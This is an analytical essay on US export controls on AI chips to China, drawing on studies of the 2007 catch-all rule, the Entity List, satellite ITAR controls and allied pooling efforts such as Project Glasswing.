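Chinese developers can rent the newest American chips abroad instead of importing them. ByteDance and Alibaba have used large numbers of them in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia (AI Frontiers, *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, 2025). US rules generally allowed this until November 2026, subject to checks on the customer and the use.

The best-known case is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2026. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the model's development. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the allegation by late July, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi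 K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). Moonshot could have rented the chips lawfully, so their use alone would not prove a violation.

The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release (BIS, 2026). The threshold described earlier equals only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A developer could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model that way. Exporters need a licence only if they know how the data centre will use the chips, so a customer could still evade the rule by hiding behind a front company.

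Early reports suggest that the rule could delay new models from Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Cornelißen calculates that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive in mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of the sources said the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

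These predictions come from anonymous insiders and don't isolate the effect of the rule. GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule took effect, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The grace period for existing data centres runs until the middle of February 2027, so most of the effect is still to come. The rental market may already have reacted. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. A drop would be expected if a group of large customers had started to leave, but it could have other causes.

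### What Chinese firms did after the 2007 rule

A rival that can't get enough technology from abroad has to develop its own. The best evidence on whether withholding technology pushes companies to do this comes from an American rule that is almost twenty years old.

In June 2007 the Commerce Department issued the China Military Catch-All Rule, which required a licence for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many exporters couldn't trace the links between Chinese companies and the army, so they stopped selling to any buyer who might put them in breach of the rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the Chinese firms that had been buying these goods.

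Their method depends on how US officials drew up the list. A draft published in 2006 covered 77 product codes. After the public objected, officials reviewed each product's military usefulness, the size of US exports and whether it was available elsewhere, then removed 18 codes and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Since officials had considered restricting both sets of goods, the two groups of firms should be fairly similar.

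The researchers followed about 10,400 firms up to 2013 and measured how the difference between the groups changed once the rule was in place. They adjusted for each firm's usual level of activity, local conditions in each year, and differences in earlier sales growth, research spending and patenting. The table gives the changes in affected firms relative to comparison firms.

| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share, in percentage points | Change in amount |
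|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patents related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |

The rule stopped most of the trade, and firms didn't make up for it by importing more from other countries. They did more research, much of it unrelated to the goods they had lost. Private companies account for most of the increase. Some of the percentage increases are large because the starting point was so low. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65%, but the share of firms applying for one in a given year rose by only about 1.1 percentage points.

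Domestic suppliers responded in a more focused way. Liu and colleagues examined about 2,000 Chinese manufacturers that sold to the firms in the study. Among those in industries that made the controlled goods, applications for related patents rose by 361%, again from a very low base. Their R&D spending and other patents showed no clear change. One weakness is that the records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, and the researchers assumed that the same relationships had existed since 2000. Some of these suppliers may have won their customers after 2007 because they had learned to make the restricted goods, which would exaggerate the effect.

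The main results held up in most of the checks. When the researchers paired each affected firm with a very similar one, patenting still rose clearly, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which used a much smaller sample because it needs complete records for every firm, gave estimates of similar size, but several were too imprecise to rely on. The increase in patents related to the controlled goods held up under both methods. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased, which makes it less likely that firms were just filing copies of foreign inventions.

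### Why more patents need not mean a smaller gap

This study does not prove that export controls backfire. A patent does not show that a firm can make a product as good as the one it used to import. The affected firms did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. The gap between two countries also depends on how quickly the leader advances, and the study has no data on that.

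The comparison between firms also can't show how much total research in China changed. If the affected firms hired engineers away from the others, the gap between the two groups would grow even if the country did no more research. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research lasted or made firms more productive, and whether the controls were worthwhile overall.

The models of Bai and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues would predict the extra research. But the 2007 study doesn't measure how much foreign knowledge firms lost, and in Ma and colleagues' simulation that loss outweighed the extra research.

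The 2007 restrictions were also much narrower than today's. The products on the 2007 list made up about 6% of China's imports from the United States, and Chinese firms could still buy most other foreign machines and materials while they developed substitutes. A Chinese company trying to replace Nvidia's chips today also faces American and allied restrictions on the memory, design services and manufacturing equipment it would need.

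### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List is a US blacklist that restricts sales to named organisations rather than sales of particular goods. Washington used to add about 10 Chinese companies a year, according to CSIS, but it added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary study, examined what happened to the listed companies and the businesses around them.

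Chinese companies listed by Washington applied for more patents, especially invention patents, the more valuable kind. Unlisted Chinese firms that imported the same products also spent more on R&D and patented more, possibly because they worried that they would be listed next. Share prices of the listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose around the time of the announcements, while those of their American suppliers fell. The Chinese suppliers later earned higher profits.

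This result agrees with the 2007 study on the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence that the restrictions caused it. Washington lists companies because they are making progress in sensitive fields, and such companies would probably have patented more anyway. The 2007 study has a better comparison group because it compares restricted products with products that officials nearly restricted.

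Not all the research agrees. Liu, Ruan and Zheng cite a 2024 study by Han and colleagues, who used patent citations to work out which sectors supply technology to others. Sanctions on sectors that supply technology reduced innovation, productivity and profits among Chinese firms, while sanctions on sectors that use it increased all three. AI developers depend on chips, so chip controls could hold back China's AI labs even while bringing more business to its chipmakers.

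### China's own AI chips

Huawei made an estimated 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* mentions that Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 earlier that year, although the two counts may not cover the same models. Huawei's output still fell far short of Chinese demand.

Chip counts overstate Huawei's position because each of its chips does less than an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It expects that share to drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei plans to make much better chips over this period, but Nvidia is also improving its chips and making more of them.

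One obstacle is manufacturing. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories have to make fine circuit patterns with older equipment, exposing the same layer several times. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Another obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which holds data next to the processor and supplies it quickly enough to keep the chip busy. Without enough of this memory, a chipmaker can have plenty of processors and still be unable to finish them. AI Frontiers reported forecasts that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it found new imports of the memory.

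Chinese developers also have practical reasons to prefer Nvidia, whose software is more mature and whose chips are more reliable than Huawei's. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that Huawei's chips had many defects and that its supply was spread across many developers, so few of them had enough chips in one place for a very large training run. AI Frontiers found that 100 of the 103 Chinese AI models it counted from 2024 were trained on American hardware.

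### When Beijing turns down American chips

The American decision to sell the H200 to China tested Chinese demand for foreign chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could narrow the performance gap between withheld and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei has no plans for a chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027. Chinese labs that are short of compute therefore have a strong reason to buy the H200.

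When Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. The Chinese government has the same reasons to discourage purchases of the much stronger H200. Each H200 could replace several Huawei chips, and a data centre full of them would depend on a supplier that Washington might cut off again. Discouraging purchases protects Chinese chipmakers at the expense of Chinese AI developers, at least for a few years. In April 2026, four months after President Trump announced the decision to allow H200 sales, Epoch AI still described the effect of looser American rules on legal shipments as uncertain.

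If China refuses chips it is free to buy, some of its shortage is its own choice, and some of its chip industry's growth would have happened without American controls. But Beijing might have been much more relaxed about depending on Nvidia if Washington had never shown it was willing to cut off the supply.

### The gap in chips and in models

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures are based on where the chips are, so they leave out whatever compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which is why the November rule could matter so much.

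The lead in models is much smaller. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. This is a forecast, not a measurement of the present gap. A common way to measure the gap is to count the months between the first American model to reach a certain score on a test and the first Chinese model to do so. The result depends on the test, and a model trained on a competitor's answers may do better on familiar questions than on new work. Comparisons of public releases also miss any model that an American company keeps for its own use.

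Chinese developers can be only months behind in models despite a sevenfold gap in compute because they have rented chips, used smuggled ones, copied answers and become more efficient. They can also concentrate scarce chips on training one good model. The shortage may then affect how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can run more than the quality of their best release.

### Did the controls create a shortage or a competitor?

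Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers wouldn't pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, or move their training to Malaysia, if they had enough compute at home. Moonshot expects that its release schedule would slow by half without overseas chips, which suggests that Huawei can't fill the gap soon. The controls on memory and manufacturing equipment also hold back the Chinese chip industry that is supposed to replace Nvidia. On this view, the controls work well where Washington enforces them, and China has good models because of gaps in enforcement.

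Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers with no better option, which years of government policy had failed to do. CSIS notes that Beijing wanted to end its dependence on American technology long before 2022, but says the controls won over Chinese companies and research organisations that had been less committed. During the brief restriction on chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and its sense of urgency continued after the restriction ended. The 2007 study found the same kind of reaction among suppliers. Critics accept that China is short of chips now but think the United States is giving up a long-term advantage for a temporary one.

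Both could be right, because the controls increase demand for a Chinese chipmaker's products but also make those products harder to manufacture. Which effect is stronger could change over time. If China learns to make its own lithography machines and memory, the main obstacles will be gone and the extra demand will remain.

Comparing China today with China in 2022 is a poor way to judge the controls, because some of the changes would have happened anyway. Without the controls, China would surely have bought more Nvidia chips, but perhaps not enough to match the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less money to spend on compute, though the chip shortage may be part of the reason their revenue is low. Beijing would still have subsidised a domestic chip industry, but fewer customers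 would have been willing to buy from it.

Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's would be better evidence than Huawei's output, which can grow while China falls further behind. If that share shrinks towards 1% by 2028, as Epoch AI expects, the claim that the controls created a serious competitor will look weak for that period. If it grows, and Chinese companies choose Huawei chips when they could freely buy American ones, the critics will have a much stronger case. Researchers could also repeat the 2007 comparison for newer restrictions, measuring the performance and cost of Chinese substitutes instead of patents.

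The November rule may provide a more immediate test, because some Chinese labs relied heavily on chips rented abroad and others did not. If the labs that relied on rented chips fall behind the others after February 2027, that would be good evidence that a lack of compute held them back, provided researchers can separate its effect from that of the crackdown on distillation. If the labs keep to their usual schedules, either they have found other ways to get chips or they needed fewer than the insiders thought.

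## What restriction costs the country that restricts

When a Chinese company can't buy an American chip, an American company may lose a sale. The lost profit is a real cost. But a government that restricts exports to stay ahead has more reason to worry about lost innovation, because controls don't widen its lead if they slow its own country's research as much as the rival's.

### How lost sales could reduce innovation

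Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million of them, so each extra sale helps pay for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates how much research the United States could lose if its chipmakers could no longer sell to China. The estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours minimal controls on chips.

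American chipmakers sold about $77 billion of chips to China in 2024, roughly a quarter of their revenue, and spent 17.7% of revenue on research and development (R&D). If they lost every Chinese sale and kept spending the same share, R&D would fall by about $14 billion a year, or 24% of the industry's total. Actual controls are much narrower. In Long's mildest scenario, a blacklist of particular Chinese companies costs American chipmakers a tenth of their Chinese sales and a little over $1 billion of R&D spending.

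Both results assume that the chipmakers find no other buyers and that their research spending falls in proportion to revenue. A company with other customers waiting could sell the chips to them, and one with large profits could protect its research budget.

Controls can also reduce innovation in ways that have little to do with revenue. Demanding customers show a supplier what its next product needs to do, and the supplier can apply those lessons to what it sells everyone else. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) adds that licensing takes staff and time, that small companies may stop making controlled products, and that unpredictable rules make research hard to plan. The American memory-chip maker Micron, for example, waited for decisions on its licences for China while some American competitors concluded that they needed no licence and kept selling.

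Foreign buyers may also redesign their products to avoid American parts, a practice known as designing out. In October 2020, ASML's chief executive said the company was looking at non-American alternatives for some of its measurement tools. A buyer who has paid for a redesign has little reason to switch back, so American suppliers can keep losing sales after the control is lifted.

### What happened to American suppliers

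*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) exam‌ines American companies with Chinese customers that Washington had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It identifies these suppliers from a database of who supplies whom, and compares them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

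In the 20 days after a listing, the average affected supplier's share price fell 2.5% relative to what wider market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value. Across the 156 suppliers in the sample, which covers 2010 to 2022, that comes to about $130 billion.

The suppliers' businesses also shrank relative to the comparison group:

| Outcome | Change after the listing |
|---|---|
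| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average level |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No clear change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | −60% to −68% |
| Number of American customers | No clear change |

Banks made fewer long-term loans to these suppliers, charged them higher interest and wanted the money back sooner.

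The controls reduced sales by more than the rules required. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. The suppliers found no replacement customers at home, in allied Asian countries or in the European Union within three years. The study counts customers rather than the value of their orders, so suppliers may have sold more to existing customers, but not enough to keep revenue from falling.

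The estimates of revenue and employment may exaggerate the damage because the researchers left out some cases. Washington often lists a Chinese company's subsidiaries one after another, and the researchers dropped 17 cases in which a later listing hurt the supplier's share price more than the first. They wanted to exclude listings that hardly affected trade, but doing so also favours large effects. With the 17 cases included, the results pointed in the same direction but were less precise.

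### From share prices to research

A share price reflects the profits investors expect. A company that loses a profitable customer will be worth less even if it keeps every engineer and project, so the $130 billion does not measure lost innovation. Crosignani and colleagues take the steady capital spending as a sign that the suppliers' long-term prospects had not changed much. But capital spending pays mainly for buildings and machines, while research budgets go largely on salaries. These companies cut staff, so their research may have shrunk even though their capital spending did not.

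A preliminary study by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, which also covers the American suppliers of listed companies, found no clear change in the share of revenue that suppliers spent on R&D. Since their revenue fell, an unchanged share means less money for research. If revenue fell by the 8.6% that Crosignani and colleagues found, R&D spending would be 8.6% lower too.

The suppliers' patents also became less valuable, as measured by the rise in a company's share price when it receives a patent, and later patents cited them less. The same invention is worth less to a company that has lost part of its market, so the lower value doesn't prove that the inventions were worse. The drop in citations is stronger evidence that quality declined.

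Another of the study's results makes the cause less certain. After the listings, R&D spending fell as a share of revenue across the suppliers' industries, but not at the suppliers. If the controls had caused the drop, it should have been largest at the suppliers, since they lost customers. Something else may have been changing in those industries at the same time.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found no general fall in patenting among American companies in the technical fields where Washington had listed Chinese companies. American companies that had previously worked with Chinese inventors did patent less. For them, losing research partners may have mattered more than losing customers. The study also found that listed Chinese companies patented less, which contradicts Liu, Ruan and Zheng.

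The closest evidence on AI chips comes from CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which compares 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries over the two years before and the two years after each set of controls. It counts companies as affected if their managers had told investors that the controls affected them. After Huawei's listing in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised R&D spending by about 30%, while patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the chip controls of October 2022, R&D spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others.

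CSIS doesn't credit the controls with this growth. The 2022 rules affected the companies that sold to AI data centres, just as demand took off. The study also sampled only companies that were in a leading share index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out. The results make a collapse in research look very unlikely, but they can't show whether research would have grown even faster without the controls.

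### American satellites under weapons rules

Export controls on satellites provide a longer record. In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped Chinese investigators with this failure and an earlier one, and the US government later fined them. Members of Congress feared that the help would improve China's missiles, and in March 1999 a law passed by Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. These rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China.

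The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed companies affected by the change. Officials refused less than 1% of ITAR licence applications between 2003 and 2006, yet companies reported $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales, mainly because licensing took so long. These lost sales averaged $588 million a year, about 12 times the $49 million the industry spent annually on compliance. Compliance was a heavier burden for small suppliers than for the large contractors they supplied.

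In a later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 257 organisations reported that export controls had led foreign customers to design out American products or avoid buying them. One company turned down a Canadian satellite supplier's order for magnets because it couldn't tell whether the rules applied, even though the customer had said they didn't. Another said European buyers asked local suppliers to copy its products. Those suppliers could then sell worldwide, including in the United States, and their larger sales lowered their costs.

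A hundred organisations had changed their research spending. Some companies saw no point in developing products that few customers would be allowed to buy. Among organisations that used the export control system, 28% of universities had changed their research, compared with 9% of companies. Universities export few goods, but they may need a licence before a foreign student or professor can see controlled technology. *An Analysis of the Impacts of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2016), which calls for the repeal of ITAR, argues that such limits also shrink the pool of people defence companies can hire. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models created a similar problem for foreign researchers who used them.

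### How much of the decline was due to the controls

Estimates of the total losses vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual figure in the 2007 survey. The 2014 survey found losses of $988 million to $2 billion over four years. All three figures come from companies or their trade group, which stood to benefit from looser rules.

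Figures for the American share of the world satellite market also differ. Critics of the controls often cite the sharp decline reported in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) and by The Space Review. In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) argues that these critics have misread the decline.

| Source | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005 |
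| Via Satellite | 61% in 2000 | 41% in 2005 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% afterwards |
| CNAS | About 75% before the new rules | Less than half in 2012 |
| Hoffner | Not given as a single figure | 69% in 2013 |

The sources probably count different things. The Air Force study found that the American share fell by 20% for all commercial communications satellites, but by only 10% for those in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation.

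Hoffner's main objection is that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied, so revenue from the supposed period of light regulation came mostly from orders placed under strict regulation. The fall after 1999 also coincided with the dot-com crash, when the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and a third, Teledesic, cancelled a large planned satellite order. European governments had their own reasons to build up a space industry, including security and jobs.

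By Hoffner's figures, the American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached a record in 2013, while ITAR still applied. This is good evidence that the controls did not cause a permanent decline. But Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher without them. A recovery among satellite manufacturers also doesn't show that the makers of antennas or atomic clocks won back their foreign customers.

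The history of "ITAR-free" satellites is just as mixed. The French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites as free of controlled American parts in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in 2005. The Space Review reports that Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites subject to American controls and bought European ones. But by 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the product line. US investigators found that its best-selling "ITAR-free" model contained American parts whose suppliers had never obtained the right licences, which suggests that replacing every American component was much harder than replacing one.

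In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back under the Commerce Department's export rules (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014). Sales to China remained banned, so the reform was aimed at the cost of controlling sales to other countries. Those controls had brought little obvious security benefit.

The Air Force study found that even in this industry, overall R&D spending grew by an average of 8% a year from 2003, mostly because smaller suppliers were investing to stay competitive. The satellite case shows that slow, broad controls drive customers away, but it provides much less evidence that they reduce innovation across an industry.

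### Why AI chips may be different

Makers of advanced AI chips often have other customers waiting if they lose a foreign order, whereas satellite manufacturers usually did not. For example, a company might be able to make 100 chips and have orders for 130, of which 20 come from China. If the government bans sales to China, the company still has 110 orders and sells all 100 chips, so it loses little apart from a possible fall in price. If it had only 90 orders, including the 20 from China, the ban would cut its sales from 90 to 70.

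Nvidia's results in 2025 mostly resemble the first case. When Washington began to require licences to export the H20 to China in April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had agreed to buy. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Nvidia couldn't easily sell the finished H20s elsewhere, because customers outside China could buy better chips, but it could still use future manufacturing capacity for other products. Its revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter ending in April to $57.0 billion in the quarter ending in October, when it sold almost no H20s.

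This growth doesn't prove that the controls cost Nvidia nothing. Nvidia estimated that it would lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the quarter after the charge. The true loss would be smaller if making those H20s would have used capacity that Nvidia needed for other chips. Even if the November 2026 rule caused the whole 7% drop in rental prices described earlier, the loss of Chinese demand had lowered them only modestly by late November.

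Nvidia's designers and suppliers also still have demanding customers to learn from. CSIS notes that the United States has the most advanced cloud companies and AI developers, and that makers of chipmaking equipment still work closely with leading manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Losing Chinese customers would do more harm in a field where China had the most advanced users.

Jensen Huang's objection is mainly about the longer term. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that the controls had given Chinese competitors more determination and government support. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but strong current sales don't refute it, because a company can sell every chip it makes this year while a competitor gains the customers and experience it will need later.

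### When the cost would return

The most immediate danger is a fall in demand. If the large cloud companies cut their spending on AI, Nvidia could have spare chips and no permission to sell them to Chinese companies that still wanted them. Satellite manufacturers faced something like this after 2000, when their home market collapsed soon after the government had made exporting harder. Controls that cost companies little in a boom can therefore cost them much more in a slump, when they are also most likely to cut research.

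A rival supplier could also become large enough to compete outside China. Huawei can spread its design costs over customers who have few alternatives, and each new customer gives programmers another reason to write software for its chips. It is still far from that size because it produces much less computing power than Nvidia. The loss would become serious if buyers in other countries who could choose either company began to choose Huawei.

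The cost also depends on which products the government restricts. A shortage of AI chips doesn't help companies that make ordinary memory chips or factory equipment, which may have no other buyers waiting. Their lost sales might go to foreign competitors. In Long's model of a complete break with China, South Korean companies gain the most, about $21 billion a year, largely in memory chips, while Chinese companies gain about $9 billion. Much of the lost revenue would then fund research in allied countries. That is a smaller security problem for the United States than if it went to China, but American companies would still lose the revenue.

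Crosignani and colleagues suggest that governments may need to support domestic demand for the products they restrict. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $280 billion for research and chip manufacturing, but new factories take years to build, and the suppliers in their study lost revenue within three years. Faster licensing would cost much less and would address the delays that satellite companies complained about most. For AI chips, the first warning would probably be unsold stock of products that Nvidia can sell anywhere. Unlike the H20s left over in 2025, such stock would mean that no other buyer was waiting.

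## What allies gain by pooling capability

Restricting exports shrinks the market that pays for a country's research. Sharing technology with allies can enlarge that market and bring in money, skills and warnings that the leading country lacks. How much the allies gain depends on what they share. For example, four countries can all use copies of the same trained model, but they have to take turns using the same chips.

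### Costs, skills and markets

If four allies each want a model that costs $4 billion to train, they can spend $16 billion training four separately, or train one together, copy it and pay $1 billion each. With n equal partners, each saves 1 − 1/n of the fixed cost. That is half with two partners, three-quarters with four and 90% with ten, so most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Sharing hardware saves much less. Four allies with a joint data centre of 100,000 chips have 25,000 each on average, roughly what each could have bought alone, although they can take turns running jobs that would be too big for any one of them.

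*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. A country of Britain's size might be able to afford such a cluster only by sharing the cost with allies. The United States needs allies' money much less, because private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026.

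Allies have more to offer the United States in skills and equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists Dutch lithography machines, chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap industrial electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. But companies already combine most of these through ordinary trade. Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC buys machines from ASML. An agreement between governments adds most for things that markets don't sell, such as secret intelligence, or when a shortage might tempt one member to hoard supplies.

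A larger market is most valuable for products that are expensive to develop and easy for foreign buyers to replace. American satellite parts were both, and licence-free trade with allies could have saved some of the sales their makers lost to slow licensing. Such trade would help Nvidia less, since it has had little trouble finding other buyers for its best chips.

### Warning and common defence

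Allies who watch for the same attacker can detect more attacks than any of them would alone. If each of five countries has a 20% chance of noticing an attack, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The gain is smaller if they all rely on the same sensors, because they will tend to miss the same attacks. Pooling also helps little if the attacker uses a different method against each country.

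AI could make shared warnings more useful by letting an attacker repeat one method against many targets. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and that the agent had done most of the tactical work. Anyone who learned of the method early could look for it on their own networks. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence.

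Allies also run much of the same software on connected networks, so an intruder who breaks into one country's network may be able to reach another's. A repair in one country can therefore protect the others.

### Lending a capability or handing over the means to make it

A government can let an ally use a finished capability while keeping the means to produce it. British submarines carry American Trident missiles, but Britain does not make the missiles and depends on the United States to supply them. An ally that sends queries to an American model is similarly dependent, because the developer can cut off access. An ally that has the weights can run that model indefinitely, but to build the next one it would also need the training methods, the data, the chips and experienced engineers, and the United States could not take back what those engineers had learned.

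The intermediate option, running a model domestically, is fairly cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build the infrastructure for sensitive government work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas competing at the frontier costs billions, and more each year. The model would become outdated, but much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through network logs, does not need the newest one.

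### The race to repair software

A coalition that gets an AI model for finding software flaws before its rivals do is safer only if its members use the lead time to find flaws, write patches to fix them, and install the patches.

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to pool AI capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also mentions more than 40 further organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits.

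By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

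Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It published figures for each stage of the work:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Proved real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
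| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were real, but people agreed with its severity ratings only 62% of the time. The security company VulnCheck also questions the ratings, since a flaw matters less if attackers can't reach the faulty code or the maintainers already know about it.

The biggest drop is at the end, where only 14% of the reported flaws had patches. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticises the company for this and for withholding the details that would let outsiders check its claims. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic here, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

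Anthropic replies that many of the reports were recent, that it may have missed some patches, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were much faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A coalition would therefore gain more by giving access to the people who can change the code, and by paying for more maintainers, than by finding more flaws.

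The time available is short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and users then had to install the patch. In a European Union survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). For those providers, writing and installing a patch would use up more than half of a six-month lead, not counting the time needed to check and report the flaw. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who install it late may be in more danger than before.

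A patch to open-source software protects Chinese users as well as allied ones. The coalition still benefits because it chooses which programs to fix first, and its rivals can no longer use any secret flaws they were planning to exploit.

### Who outside the United States has access

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the organisations or countries. Anthropic consulted the US government beforehand and required each new organisation to meet its security conditions. Ten days later, the US government restricted the newer Mythos 5, showing that a government could overrule such arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, was again limited to a small set of vetted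 organisations.

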